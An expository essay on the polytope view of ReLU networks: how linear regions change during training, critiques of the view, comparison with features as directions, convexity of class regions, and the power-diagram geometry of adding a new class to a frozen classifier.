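Fan, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Simple Polytopes*, studied the shape of polytopes by counting their faces, or flat sides. A polytope can have as many faces as the network has units, and they describe how to construct networks that reach this limit. Ordinary networks stayed well below it. They trained a network with two layers of 20 units to predict which COVID-19 patients were at high risk. During training its polytopes became fewer and slightly more complicated, but none ended with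 more than 22 of a possible 40 faces. For a small convolutional network trained on handwritten digits, a random search found an average of 1,677 faces per polytope out of 26,796 possible. The search can miss faces, and it started from images of random pixels rather than digits.

Gaines and Bi found a general reason. In a fully connected ReLU network of any width and depth, the average number of faces is at most 2d, twice the number of inputs, for all but exceptional weights. The three lines of the toy network have nine stretches, and each is a side of two polytopes, so the average is 18/7, or about 2.6. With the second-layer unit g there are 19 stretches and 13 polytopes, and the average rises to about 2.9. More units in the last layer, or in new layers after it, would raise it further, but never past 4. For 784 inputs the limit is 1,568, not far from what Fan and colleagues found by searching.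 (Their average could exceed it because a random image is more likely to land in a large polytope than in a small one.)

The limit applies to trained and untrained networks alike, so an average close to it is little evidence of what a network has learned. The average does show how many ways there are to leave a polytope. A photograph of a giraffe may be close to one boundary in a direction that matters and to a thousand others in directions in which photographs don't vary.

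Gaines and Bi also counted the boundaries crossed on the shortest route between polytopes. Networks with four layers of 16 units had about 624,000 polytopes with four inputs and about 5 million with five. But they estimated that the two polytopes farthest apart were only about 76 crossings from each other with four inputs and 71 with five. They prove an upper limit on this distance that depends on width and depth but not on the number of inputs.

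They recommend such routes over the Hamming distance between codes because a path may have to cross the same bent boundary more than once. In the toy network with g, the points (0.2, 0.2) and (0.9, 0.9) have the codes 1100 and 1110, which differ in one digit. But every path between them passes through the band where g is on, so it crosses the boundary of g at least twice and the slanting line at least once. Polytopes whose codes differ in one digit need not be neighbours, which is another reason not to judge similarity directly from the codes.

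Some differences did depend on the data. In networks trained on house prices, handwritten digits and small photographs, Gaines and Bi found that polytopes containing training examples tended to have more neighbours than the maximum possible average across all polytopes. Size may partly explain this, because large polytopes are more likely to contain an example. In the two classifiers, polytopes containing data were also more often unbounded than polytopes in general, but in the house-price network they were less often unbounded. Gaines and Bi suggest that a classifier may need most of its boundaries in the space between classes, which leaves the examples in the outer polytopes. They studied only networks that had finished training, so they could not see how the boundaries got there.

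### How the boundaries move

Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024), in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, tracked the boundaries during training. Around an image, they took a small step forward and backward along each of 25 random perpendicular directions, which gave 50 points. They ran the points through the first layer and counted the units whose sum was positive at some points and negative at others, since the boundary of such a unit must pass between them. They did the same at each later layer. The result, which they call local complexity, is a version of polytope density for a small neighbourhood instead of a line. Each layer distorts the neighbourhood, so the measure is approximate and the steps have to be small. It also ignores how much the affine map changes at each boundary.

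The title of their paper refers to grokking, a sudden improvement on new examples long after a network has fitted its training examples almost perfectly. They looked for a similar delay with adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to mislead the network. One network had four layers of 200 units and was trained on 1,000 handwritten digits for 100,000 steps. They also studied small language models and convolutional networks trained on small photographs.

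In most of these networks, the density around the images fell a little at first, then rose until the network fitted its training examples. Much later it fell again, around both training and test images. In the digit network, this late fall began after about 10,000 steps, roughly when the network started to classify adversarial examples correctly. The density around random points fell too, so it wasn't obvious where the boundaries had gone. Exact drawings of a flat slice through three training images showed that the boundaries had concentrated along the border between classes, leaving large polytopes around the images. Humayun and colleagues call this *region migration*.

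The early part of this pattern agrees with what Hanin and Rolnick saw in their digit networks. The distance from a typical point to the nearest boundary first grew and then shrank, while the number of polytopes along a line stayed close to the number of units. They stopped training after 20 passes through the data, perhaps too early to see the late fall. At least in these networks, training seems to rearrange the polytopes more than it adds new ones.

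The migration has exceptions, despite the word "always" in the paper's title. With batch normalisation, which pulls boundaries towards the training data, the density near the images stayed higher and the delayed resistance to adversarial examples did not appear. In a batch-normalised network trained on the full ImageNet collection, the density kept rising. Many image classifiers use batch normalisation, so one can't assume that their boundaries have moved away from the data. The migration came sooner in wider and deeper networks, and later when the network had to memorise random labels. Humayun and colleagues say they have no theory of why it happens so late.

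*On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (Patel and Montúfar, 2024) provided part of the theory. Patel and Montúfar add random noise to the biases and define density as the average area of boundary per unit of volume near the data. A unit contributes most at inputs where its sum is close to zero and changes steeply. They repeated the experiment on 1,000 digits and again saw a late fall in density and better resistance to adversarial examples. They also prove that low density limits how steep the network's output can be near the data, provided that the later layers don't amplify small differences too strongly. A further proof shows that small weights limit the density, and networks trained with a stronger penalty on large weights usually had lower density. But in other experiments steepness and density were related in more complicated ways, and they consider a detailed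 account of how density changes during training an open problem.

In lazy training, which occurs under some conditions, the weights stay so close to their starting values that the partition hardly changes, although the network still learns its task. This is another exception, and it matters for retraining because it means a network can learn something new without moving its boundaries much.

Other recent work mostly supports the late simplification. *A Two-Phase Perspective on Deep Learning Dynamics* (2025) uses a different measure, the linear mapping number, which equals the number of polytopes in simple cases. Both this measure and local complexity keep falling after the training loss has levelled off. According to *Deep Neural Networks Training Efficiency* (2026), the linear mapping number also works for networks whose units aren't piecewise linear. *Grokking in the Ising Model* (2025),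 which studies networks trained on a standard model of magnetism, describes the border between classes as corrugated while the network memorises and smoother later. It attributes the migration of boundaries to the penalty on large weights, but Humayun and colleagues also observed migration without that penalty.

This suggests that the animal classifier, if it trained for long enough and without batch normalisation, has large polytopes around typical giraffes and zebras and many small ones near the border between them. We can't tell from these measurements which side of the border an okapi would fall on, or whether it would fall among the small polytopes.

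### Are polytopes mostly noise?

Dmitry Vaintrob, in *On polytopes*, accepts the finding about migration but doubts that polytopes are the right thing to study. Vaintrob first argues that there are too many to list. A layer of d units without biases, each connected to a different one of d inputs, has 2ᵈ polytopes, one for each pattern of positive and negative inputs, so any procedure that lists them takes at least 2ᵈ steps. This is correct, and Gaines and Bi ran into the same problem, stopping two of their searches after 8 million polytopes. Vaintrob adds that even a single polytope can't be fully described, because counting its edges and corners is so hard. Its faces are easier to find, and the method of Gaines and Bi does this by solving one linear programming problem per unit. A theory of concepts has to describe what happens around particular inputs, which doesn't require listing every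 polytope or every corner.

Vaintrob's next premise is that the polytopes of a trained network are like the segments in a drawing of a sine curve made by joining randomly chosen points on the curve with straight lines. The drawing may be good, but the lengths of the segments depend on which points were picked and carry almost no information about the sine function. Several results point the same way. Networks with three polytopes and networks with seven can solve nearly the same exclusive-or problem. The number of polytopes after training stays close to the number at random initial weights, and the average number of faces per polytope is limited by the number of inputs, whatever the task.

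Vaintrob does think that averages are informative. Approximating a curve with straight segments takes more of them where it bends sharply, so on average a network should have more and smaller polytopes where its function is more curved. On this view, Humayun and colleagues measured curvature indirectly. Vaintrob compares the network to a loose trampoline with small magnets glued to it. A large magnet underneath pulls some of them down and pushes the others up. At first each small magnet makes its own dent or bump. Later the tension spreads, and neighbouring magnets of the same kind form flat plateaus with steep edges, so the curvature moves from the individual magnets to the borders between groups. Vaintrob offers this as an illustration and doesn't claim that networks obey the same equations.

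But density does not always track curvature, as the toy network with a weight of −200 and the widest networks of Gamba and colleagues show. Curvature depends both on how many boundaries there are and on how much the map changes at each. These exceptions hardly strengthen the case for polytopes, because they mean that counting boundaries can mislead even when one averages over many of them.

In the discussion of the post, David Holmes suggested addressing this gap with polyhedral currents, a mathematical tool that records where the walls are and how much the derivative changes at each one. Vaintrob answered that the exact pieces are incidental, because they only approximate a roughly smooth function, and that the ordinary version of the tool would be enough. Experiments by Humayun and colleagues give this answer some support, because they found similar migration in networks with GELU units,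 which have no exact polytopes.

Much of the remaining discussion concerned tropical geometry, a branch of mathematics that deals with piecewise linear functions, among other things. Vaintrob had compared applying it to neural networks to looking for DNA patterns in the stars. Another commenter thought this was overconfident, arguing that randomness is no reason to give up on polytopes, because any ReLU network can be written as the difference of two convex piecewise linear functions, which are easier to analyse and can be studied statistically. Vaintrob replied that these methods work poorly with long chains of functions and with approximate answers, and asked for a concrete prediction about networks based on them. The commenters cited uses in linear programming but offered no such prediction. Their replies make a fair case that the mathematics could be useful, but they don't show that any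 individual polytope means something.

A theory of concepts can still be based on polytopes despite this objection, if it is less precise. The affine map in a polytope is exactly what the network computes there, even if the position of the walls is accidental. But whether two giraffe photographs share a polytope is probably an accident of the starting weights, and a network trained again from a different start might separate them. Groups of polytopes are a safer basis, as are averages over many photographs that account for both the number of boundaries and the change in the map at each. Black and colleagues make this kind of claim when they say that polytope density is higher between classes than within them. To show that polytopes add anything, though, their defenders would need a case where such an average predicts how a network treats new inputs better than a direct measure of curvature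 does.

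## Whether polytopes correspond to concepts

The idea that polytopes correspond to concepts can mean that every polytope is a concept, that a concept is a group of neighbouring polytopes, or only that polytope boundaries are denser between concepts than within them. Black and colleagues argue for the second and third claims but not the first. There are simple reasons why a single polytope can't be a concept.

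One reason is that even a small network can have far more polytopes than anyone would expect it to have concepts. Gaines and Bi's networks, with only four inputs and 64 units, had hundreds of thousands of polytopes.

A single polytope can also contain several classes. Suppose the toy network, without unit g, has a decision layer with two scores, f for "exactly one" and 1 − f for "neither or both". The classifier changes its answer where f = 0.5. Inside the triangle f = x₁ + x₂, so (0.2, 0.2) gets "neither or both" and (0.3, 0.3) gets "exactly one", although both points have the code 110. The decision layer has no ReLU, so this change of answer does not create a polytope boundary. The border between two classes is therefore not normally a polytope boundary, and we can only find out whether polytope boundaries gather around it by measuring.

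### Why not single units or directions?

For about a century, neuroscientists mostly tried to explain brains one neuron at a time, with real successes such as finding cells in a frog's retina that detect small moving patches. Early interpretability researchers studied artificial units the same way. Some units respond to one recognisable thing, but many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Black and colleagues show a unit in the language model GPT2-Medium that responds to commas in lists, to adjectives such as "small", "lame" and "tired", and to some prepositions. GPT-4, a later and much larger model, wrote short explanations for the 307,000 units of GPT-2. According to *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, only 5,203 of these explanations, or 1.7%, captured more than half of the variation in a unit's activity. Some may have failed because GPT-4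 explained the units poorly, but that probably doesn't account for nearly all of the failures.

Polysemantic units are usually explained by superposition, because if a layer represents more features than it has units, some units must respond to several features. But polysemantic units can also exist without superposition. Suppose a layer stores two features in two numbers, before any ReLU step, one along the direction (1, 1) and the other along (1, −1). Each number changes with both features, so neither number has a single meaning. The two directions are perpendicular, so each feature can still be read exactly by measuring along its own direction. The view that features are directions works best in this case.

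If the same two numbers also represented a third feature, the features would be in superposition, and the network would need thresholds to keep them apart. In an example from Black and colleagues, one unit responds to cat ears, car wheels and clock faces, and another responds to dog noses, dumbbells and car wheels. A later unit that switches on only when both are active will detect cars and ignore the other four things. A list of the features' directions doesn't include the threshold that makes this possible.

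Black and colleagues also objected that a direction can change its meaning when an activation only gets longer, as happened when the classification of the photograph changed from cougar to cheetah. The same thing happens in the toy classifier's input space. The points (0.2, 0.2), (0.4, 0.4) and (0.9, 0.9) all lie in the same direction from the origin, but the classifier outputs "neither or both", then "exactly one", then "neither or both" again. A direction's meaning is therefore reliable only within some range of lengths, which the features-as-directions view doesn't specify. Black and colleagues hoped that polytope boundaries would supply that range.

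### Clusters of activations and clusters of codes

"Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens" defines a feature as a group of nearby polytopes that apply similar affine maps. Its first prediction is that when a direction has several meanings, each belongs to a separate region of activation space that has only that meaning.

To look for such regions, they collected activations from InceptionV1 and from GPT2-small, a small language model, and grouped them with HDBSCAN, which finds dense clusters of points. Lee Sharkey, one of the two lead authors, later explained that for InceptionV1 they took all of a layer's channels at one fixed position in the image, which gave one list of numbers per photograph. He said that for GPT2-small they took six tokens (words or parts of words) from each 1,024-token passage and recorded 3,072 values for each token.

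Most of the clusters had one recognisable meaning, as judged by researchers looking at examples. Some clusters in InceptionV1 contained particular kinds of animal, and some in the later layers of GPT2-small were for DNA strings or specific emotional states. For one layer of InceptionV1, the researchers show clusters picked at random from those with enough images, so at least these were not chosen for their clarity.

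They then replaced each activation in GPT2-small with its spline code, measured how many digits differed between codes, and clustered again. The clusters still made sense. One cluster in the early layers contained both "http" and "https", and one in the later layers contained different expressions for groups of patients in medical trials. Black and colleagues found this mildly surprising because a code records only which units are on, not how strongly. They reasoned that a code represents a long list of inequalities, which together confine the activation to a small region and so preserve much of the information about its size.

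This experiment shows that activations that are close together have similar codes, but it can't show that training put the boundaries in meaningful places. Even in a layer with random weights, two nearby activations usually lie on the same side of most boundaries, so their codes are similar. If the activations already form meaningful clusters, their codes should too.

The clusters are also weaker evidence for the prediction than they look. A commenter in the online discussion of the paper pointed out that one would expect a network to place similar examples close together. It would be more surprising if activations' positions along a single polysemantic direction fell into separate clumps with one meaning each. The experiments didn't test this, because they clustered whole lists of values.

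Black and colleagues also looked for directions with a single meaning (monosemantic directions). They used non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which approximates every activation as a sum of positive amounts of a few fixed patterns, each of which is a direction. They extracted 64 such directions from layer 4 of GPT2-small, measured the angle between each direction and every activation in their sample, and checked which code clusters the best-aligned activations came from. If a direction changed its meaning from polytope to polytope, activations with unrelated meanings should have aligned with it. Instead, the directions were largely monosemantic, and the researchers found monosemantic directions in InceptionV1 using the same procedure.

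This result weakens the case for a strong version of the polytope view. Because an angle doesn't depend on length, activations of any length found in real text could count as aligned with the same direction, and they still mostly had similar meanings. The authors accept that some directions keep their meaning across all the polytopes of a layer. However, they plotted only the activations with the smallest angles, so the test provides little evidence about activations in which a feature is weak or mixed with many others.

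### Are boundaries denser between classes?

The second prediction was that training places more boundaries between different classes than within a class. There are two reasons to expect this. Thresholds suppress interference between overlapping features, so boundaries should lie between the directions of those features. Also, when no flat surface can separate two classes, the network has to fold the space to separate them, as the first layer of the toy network does for exclusive-or. An affine map alone can't fold space, so the network needs boundaries between those classes.

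Black and colleagues tested the prediction in inception5a, a late layer of InceptionV1. They first drew heat maps of a flat slice through the activations for three images, computing a code for each point of a 4,096 × 4,096 grid. Boundaries were densest between the three images, but there were too many to see differences between classes. So they took pairs of images, counted the digits in which their codes differed, and divided by the straight-line distance between their activations.

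In the trained network, but not in an untrained one, the density was lower for pairs from the same class than for pairs from different classes. The difference was small but statistically very clear. Welch's t-test, which compares two averages without assuming equal spread, gave t(1873.3) = −14.7 and p = 3.8 × 10⁻⁴⁶. The difference was therefore 14.7 times its standard error, which is possible even for a tiny difference if the sample is large enough. The p-value is valid only if the pairs are independent, which they aren't if the same images appear in many of them.

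Part of the difference could come from how density was measured. If all the boundaries passed through the origin in random directions, the share of them separating two activations of equal length would be proportional to the angle between the activations. The straight-line distance grows more slowly than the angle, so the measured density would be about 6% higher for a pair at 90° than for a pair at 60°. Training pulls images of one class together, which makes their angles smaller, so the measured density within classes would be lower even if no boundary had moved towards the border. The untrained network would not show this effect because it hasn't pulled the classes together. Real boundaries don't all pass through the origin, and a similar difference appeared along a curved path between activations, where this problem should mostly disappear. The measurement method is therefore probably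 not the whole explanation, but a difference of a few percent needs this kind of check.

The difference grew in layers closer to the output. The paper explains that two photographs of dogs may have quite different lines and curves, but both will contain fur, a dog's face and a tail. In the early layers, most boundaries therefore separate details that don't matter to the class.

Batch normalisation may have kept the difference small. PyTorch's standard version of InceptionV1 uses batch normalisation, although the original network did not. Black and colleagues discovered this only after choosing the network. Humayun and colleagues later found that batch normalisation keeps boundaries close to the training images, but they measured this in the input space, not in a late layer, so the connection is a guess.

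Even taken at face value, the result holds only on average. A line from one giraffe photograph to another crosses nearly as many boundaries per unit of distance as a line from a giraffe to a zebra, so we couldn't use the number of boundaries to tell where one concept ends and another begins. The objection in *On polytopes* also applies here, since the network's function probably curves more between classes.

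### Where lengthening an activation changes its class

The third prediction was that polytope boundaries mark the range of lengths over which a direction keeps its meaning. As an activation vector grows or shrinks, the predicted class should tend to change where boundaries are dense.

Black and colleagues scaled activations in inception3a, an earlier layer of InceptionV1, and plotted the local density of polytope boundaries along with the class scores. The density peaked about halfway between the original activation and the origin. They found this peak in every direction they tried, including random ones, but not in untrained networks. Training therefore seems to produce a shell of dense boundaries around the origin, though they aren't sure why. Sharkey adds that the shell is a region many boundaries pass through, not a place where they stop.

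When they scaled activations up instead of down, the density of boundaries fell, but the class still changed, often where there were few boundaries. They concluded that boundaries mark only the inner limit of the range, and considered the prediction partly supported.

The toy classifier suggests why the outer limit is missing. Along the line from the origin through (0.2, 0.2) and (0.9, 0.9), the answer changes at (0.25, 0.25) and again at (0.75, 0.75). The only boundary that changes the map is at (0.5, 0.5), where the classifier is most confident. Up to that point, the two scores at (t, t) are 2t and 1 − 2t. The constant 1 keeps the second score higher until t reaches 0.25, after which the slopes make the first score higher. The same can happen inside any polytope because its map is affine, so lengthening an activation multiplies the linear part of each score but not the constant. Black and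 colleagues' expectation that scaling within a polytope leaves directions unaffected therefore holds only if the constants do not change which score is highest.

So we can't determine when a direction is reliable from the boundaries alone. We would also have to compare the scores inside each polytope, which is easy for a single activation but takes us back to running the network and looking at the result.

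### The case for directions

Neel Nanda, who works on mechanistic interpretability, objected in the discussion of the paper that language models such as GPT-2 largely remove the effect of length. Before each layer reads the network's running list of activations, a step called LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the list and divides by its standard deviation:

LayerNorm(x) = (x − mean of x) / (standard deviation of x)

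LayerNorm turns both (1, 2, 6) and (10, 20, 60) into roughly (−0.93, −0.46, 1.39). (The formula leaves out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and some learned multipliers and shifts that the next layer can absorb.) If an activation gets ten times longer, the next layer receives the same numbers as before, so the polytope doesn't change. The cougar experiment therefore can't be carried over to a layer that receives its input through LayerNorm.

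Nanda extended the argument by pointing out that LayerNorm divides by a number that depends on everything in the list, so adding one feature changes the size of all the others. This would make it hard to keep a concept within a particular range of lengths, so training should favour concepts that keep their meaning at every length. Sharkey agreed that this was reasonable, but replied that the layers are still nonlinear and that meaningful directions and meaningful polytopes can coexist. For instance, if every boundary passed through the origin, lengthening an activation could never move it into another polytope, and the polytopes would practically be directions.

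LayerNorm cancels the effect of lengthening a vector, but not of adding another vector to it. Adding (0, 4, 0) to (1, 2, 6) gives (1, 6, 6), which points in a different direction, so different units may activate in the next layer. The argument therefore works best when only one feature is active, but in real text many are active at once.

It also isn't clear how much the directions in GPT-2 depend on LayerNorm. *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* describes how to remove it from every GPT-2 model by further training, with only a small increase in loss (0.03 for GPT-2 XL, the largest). One could repeat the scaling experiment on these altered models. If their activations kept their meaning when scaled up, the directions would not need LayerNorm to preserve that meaning, at least once training had formed them.

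In image classifiers, the length of an activation seems to matter less in layers near the output. *Impact of Regularization on Calibration and Robustness* (2024) tested this in the last activation space of ResNet50, which has 2,048 dimensions. Starting from a correctly classified image, the experiment moved its activation towards the origin in 100 steps and recorded when the predicted class first changed. In nearly all cases, this happened after step 98. The region of each class is therefore close to a cone with its tip near the origin, and direction alone almost determines the class. This is consistent with the cougar experiment, because an activation scaled in an early layer still has to pass through the thresholds of all the later layers, while after the last activation space there are no more units to switch on or off.

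Nanda also objected that the features-as-directions view never included the claim that networks are linear. On Nanda's account, one reads meaningful directions after a nonlinear step, and the next nonlinear step turns them into new meaningful directions, whereas a purely linear map could only recombine the old ones. Every ReLU network has polytopes, even one with random weights, so their presence is not evidence that they are useful for understanding the network. To be useful, they would have to make the network easier to interpret than directions do.

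That seems right to me as a standard, and so far the polytope experiments do not meet it.

 The clusters in InceptionV1 and GPT2-small were meaningful, but so were the NMF directions, and directions are much simpler to work with.

### How could regions be combined?

Charlie Steiner, another commenter, asked how one would use polytopes to take a network's concepts apart. If a photograph of a duck and the idea of a sunny day are both directions, one can add them to get a duck on a sunny day, but the corresponding operation for regions isn't obvious. Steiner suggested that sunny photographs might put some of the units in the same state, so one could make the duck sunnier by switching those units to that state.

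One difficulty with this suggestion is that not every code exists. In the toy network, switching off the first two units of code 111 gives 001, which no input can produce. Sharkey raised the broader problem that directions found among the codes would probably share some units, so simply adding the directions together would not always work. Sharkey called this one of the major questions to answer before polytopes could be really useful, and conceded that clustering doesn't separate a concept into its parts. A cluster may have one meaning at one level, such as "duck on a sunny day", and still combine several features at a lower level.

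The paper makes the same concession when it compares clustering to having a large set of features of which only one can be active at a time. Describing 20 features that can each be present or absent takes 20 directions, but 2²⁰ clusters, or about a million. The difference also matters for new concepts. A network that has directions for striped legs and for a giraffe-like head can represent both at once when it first sees an okapi, whereas a list of clusters made from horses, zebras and giraffes has no entry for the combination.

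Overlapping regions would avoid this problem. One region could contain all activations for animals with striped legs and another all those for animals with a giraffe-like head, and the okapi would lie in both. But the simplest region of this kind contains every activation past a certain point along some direction, and with such regions the two views differ little.

Sharkey has since worked on a method that divides up a network's weights instead of its activations. Sharkey, Dan Braun, Lucius Bushnaq and others describe it in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, a paper discussed in the podcast interview AXRP's *41* (2025).

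### Are the regions of classes convex?

Each polytope is convex, but a group of polytopes need not be. In the toy classifier, (0, 0) and (1, 1) both get the answer "neither or both", while the point halfway between them gets "exactly one", so the region for "neither or both" is not convex in the input space. The first layer makes this region convex. It maps the same two inputs to (0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1), and the point halfway between these, (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), also gets the answer "neither or both" because h₁ + h₂ − 2h₃ is 0 there.

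In the last activation space of every classifier, the region where a class wins is guaranteed to be convex with flat sides, because the class must score higher than each of the others and each comparison is a linear inequality. The same is true of the region for each token in the output layer of a language model. Convexity is therefore informative only in earlier layers, where it isn't guaranteed.

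*On convex decision regions in deep network representations* (Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues, 2023) measured convexity in networks' internal representations. It builds on the cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors's hypothesis that natural human concepts are convex regions in a space where similar things lie close together. Anything between two examples of a concept is then also an example of it, which would help people learn the concept from few examples. Overlaps of convex regions are also convex, so combining concepts with "and" gives a new convex concept, though combining them with "or" may not.

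They used two measures. For the first, they took pairs of activations that the network assigned to the same class, placed ten evenly spaced points on the straight line between each pair, and ran these points through the remaining layers. The score is the share of points that the network still assigned to that class. For the second, they linked each activation to its ten nearest neighbours and found the shortest path through these links between two members of a class. The score is the share of intermediate activations on the path that belong to the class. Following the links allows for data that lie on a curved surface, which a straight line would leave.

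The networks processed photographs, movements recorded by wrist sensors, spoken digits, newsgroup posts and images of blood cells. All had been trained without class labels. To assign classes, Tětková and colleagues added a linear layer on top and kept the rest of each network frozen. In every area the regions were partly convex, and much more so than with random labels, for which the second measure is about one divided by the number of classes. Further training on the labels generally made the regions more convex.

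They also asked whether classes that were more convex before this further training were recognised better afterwards. The correlation was 0.22 for paths between neighbours and 0.24 for straight lines, each with an uncertainty of 0.06. Squaring these correlations shows that convexity accounts for only 5 or 6% of the variation in later accuracy, although the paper calls the association strong. Some classes may also be easier than others, which could make them both more convex before the training and more accurate after it. A convex region for the okapi in the old network would therefore be only a weak sign that it will be recognised well later.

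*Connecting Concept Convexity and Human-Machine Alignment in Deep Neural Networks* (Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues, 2024) compared the convexity of concept regions in image networks with people's judgments of similarity. The two were correlated, so the convex regions match human categories to some extent. Training a network to agree better with people generally made its regions more convex, but training that increased convexity had inconsistent effects on agreement with people, so convexity is probably not what causes the match.

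The convexity results don't settle whether concepts correspond to regions or directions, because some convex regions can also be described by directions. Examples are the half of a space on one side of a flat surface and the kind of cone found in ResNet50. The results do support the claim that the polytopes belonging to one class are often arranged fairly compactly in activation space, especially in later layers.

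### Clusters and circles

*Improving Fine-Tuning with Latent Cluster Correction* (Ho Thanh, 2025) gives further evidence for compact groups. Examples of the same class are scattered in the early layers of a classifier and form increasingly tight and separate clusters in later ones. The clearer the clusters are during training, the better the final accuracy tends to be. Ho Thanh used this to improve networks on the photographs of CIFAR-100, by finding communities of neighbouring activations and training with a loss function that rewards better clusters. The results are preliminary, but they come from changing the clusters and measuring the effect on accuracy, not just from a correlation.

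A direct comparison between clusters and directions was less conclusive. Sparse autoencoders are small networks that approximate each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set, and they typically account for most of the variance in a language model's activations. In *StefanHex's Shortform*, StefanHex tried k-means instead, which replaces each activation with the centre of its cluster. In what StefanHex describes as a weekend experiment, k-means explained 72 to 87% of the variance, about as much as ordinary sparse autoencoders but less than better ones. StefanHex considers this evidence neither for nor against sparse autoencoders. Still, clusters can reconstruct activations nearly as well as directions can, so good reconstruction by a sparse autoencoder is not enough to show that activations really consist of directions, though some people take it as a sign that they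 do.

Polysemanticity may also be less accidental than the example of dog noses and metal poles suggests. *Signal in the Noise*, by Gong, Lai and colleagues, reports that the odd combinations of meanings in language models are not random. It reports that similar combinations appear in models with different designs and training, and that they affect what the models do. If so, the network may treat some apparently unrelated things as related. Splitting them into separate regions with one meaning each, as Black and colleagues wanted to do, would then hide a connection that the network uses.

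Some concepts are represented as positions on circles rather than as clusters or single directions. Goodfire's *A geometric calculator* describes how part of a model adds numbers by placing each of them on several circles. One circle represents whether the number is odd or even, another its remainder after division by 5, and another its last digit. To add 6 and 8, this part of the model adds the remainders on each circle separately. It gets 0, 4 and 4, which are the remainders when 14 is divided by 2, 5 and 10.

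A circle takes up two dimensions, and the position around it represents the digit, so no single direction corresponds to "last digit" in the way that one might correspond to "striped". The circle also isn't convex, because the point halfway between two opposite digits is the centre, which represents no digit. A measure that uses straight lines would fail here, but one that follows neighbouring points around the circle would work. A ReLU network can still compute with such circles, one affine piece at a time. But the pieces would be approximations, like the straight segments in Vaintrob's drawing of a sine curve, and the circle would describe the concept better than the polytopes it passes through.

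## Adding a concept to a frozen network

In the earlier layers of a network, a concept can have almost any shape, including a circle. In the decision layer, however, the region where a class has the highest score is always convex with flat sides. If a developer adds an okapi output to the frozen animal classifier, the okapi gets one such region, cut out of the regions of the old animals. We can work out exactly which photographs of the old animals the classifier will now mislabel as okapi. Whether okapi photographs fall in the new region depends on the frozen layers and has to be measured.

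### Scores as distances

A decision layer gives class k the score w_k·z + b_k, where z is the photograph's activation in the last activation space. To turn this score into a distance, expand the squared distance from z to the point w_k/2:

‖z − w_k/2‖² = ‖z‖² − w_k·z + ‖w_k‖²/4

Solving for w_k·z and adding b_k gives

w_k·z + b_k = ‖z‖² − [‖z − w_k/2‖² − (b_k + ‖w_k‖²/4)]

The term ‖z‖² is the same for every class, so the class with the highest score is the one with the smallest bracket. The bracket is a squared distance to a centre, minus a correction that belongs to that centre. The decision layer therefore divides activation space into a power diagram, in which class k has the centre w_k/2 and the weight b_k + ‖w_k‖²/4. (This weight is a single number per cell, unlike the list of weights w_k.)

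Balestriero and colleagues proved in 2019 that the pieces of any max-affine spline form a power diagram. Their theorem covers the decision layer because the highest score is a max-affine spline with one piece per class. They use the centres w_k and the weights 2b_k + ‖w_k‖². *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Ma and Wolfinger, 2026) gives the version with centres w_k/2 and applies it to the output layer of language models. Both versions produce the same cells from different centres, so a centre need not be a typical example of its class.

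If all the cells have equal weights, the result is an ordinary Voronoi diagram, where each point belongs to the nearest centre. A common way to get one is to use the average activation of each class, μ_k, as its centre, which means setting w_k = 2μ_k and b_k = −‖μ_k‖² in the scores.

### What a new class takes from the old ones

Suppose a developer adds one output, with weights w and bias b, and leaves everything else alone. The new class has the highest score at z when

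w·z + b > w_k·z + b_k for every old class k

The conditions for the new class to have the highest score are linear inequalities, as for any other class, so the new class gets a single convex cell, which may be empty. The old scores haven't changed, so the order among the old classes is the same everywhere, even inside the new cell. Outside the cell, the highest-scoring class is therefore the same as before. The classifier can start to misclassify an old photograph only if its activations lie in the new cell.

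The proof assumes nothing about the earlier layers except that they are frozen. Forgetting, measured as the accuracy lost on an old class, is the share of that class's test photographs that the classifier used to label correctly and that now fall in the new cell. This share can't be negative, so adding an output never improves accuracy on the old classes, and deleting the new output restores the old classifier exactly.

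Suppose a classifier has a two-dimensional activation space with a giraffe output w₁ = (2, 0) and a zebra output w₂ = (−2, 0), both with zero bias. It outputs "giraffe" where z₁ is positive and "zebra" where it is negative. The centres are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), each with weight 1. An okapi output w₃ = (0, 2) is then added, with its centre at (0, 1). With b₃ = 0, its weight is also 1, and the classifier outputs "okapi" wherever z₂ is greater than |z₁|. A giraffe photograph at (0.2, 0.5) scores 0.4 for giraffe, −0.4 for zebra and 1 for okapi, so the classifier now mislabels it as an okapi.

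With b₃ = −1, the okapi's weight falls to 0, and its cell shrinks to the points where z₂ is greater than |z₁| + 0.5. The same photograph now scores 0 for okapi and keeps its old label. The label changes at b₃ = −0.6. With b₃ = −3, the cell has moved so far up that it no longer contains its centre.

Every activation has a tipping point like this one. Raising the okapi bias can only add points to the new cell, so the network may recognize more okapis but may also mistake more of the old animals for them. With the usual loss function, a higher okapi bias always reduces the loss on okapi photographs. Gradient descent on those photographs alone therefore keeps raising the bias, since the batch contains no giraffes whose loss would increase. If training continues for long enough, the new cell takes in nearly everything. Setting the weights and bias from class means avoids this problem because it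 requires no further training.

The new class has a more complicated shape in the input space. Within each polytope, the activation is an affine function of the input, so the inputs whose activations land in the new cell form one convex piece. Pieces from different polytopes may be disconnected, like the two parts of "neither or both" in the toy classifier.

### Class means as centres

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Few-Shot Learning as Cluster-Induced Voronoi Diagrams*, applied this geometry to few-shot learning, where a network has to learn a class from a handful of examples. They trained a network on one set of classes, froze it, and tested it on others. On mini-ImageNet, for example, they trained on 64 classes and tested on another 20. Each test had five new classes, with one or five labelled photographs of each, so random guessing would give 20% accuracy.

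The nearest class mean gives a Voronoi diagram, and an ordinary linear classifier gives a power diagram. In tests of the DeepVoro method, combining the two never gave the best result until the linear classifier was also made a Voronoi diagram, by requiring b_k = −‖w_k‖²/4. The full method combines 512 diagrams, made from 64 altered versions of each photograph and eight ways of rescaling the activations. With five examples per class, it reached 86.8% accuracy on mini-ImageNet, 92.6% on a collection of bird species and 89.4% on the larger tiered-ImageNet. These results were one to two percentage points better than the best earlier methods, though not all of those used the same test episodes.

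Most of that lead came from combining many diagrams. On mini-ImageNet, a single plain Voronoi diagram on frozen activations averaged 84.6% with five examples, matching the best of the earlier, much more elaborate methods.

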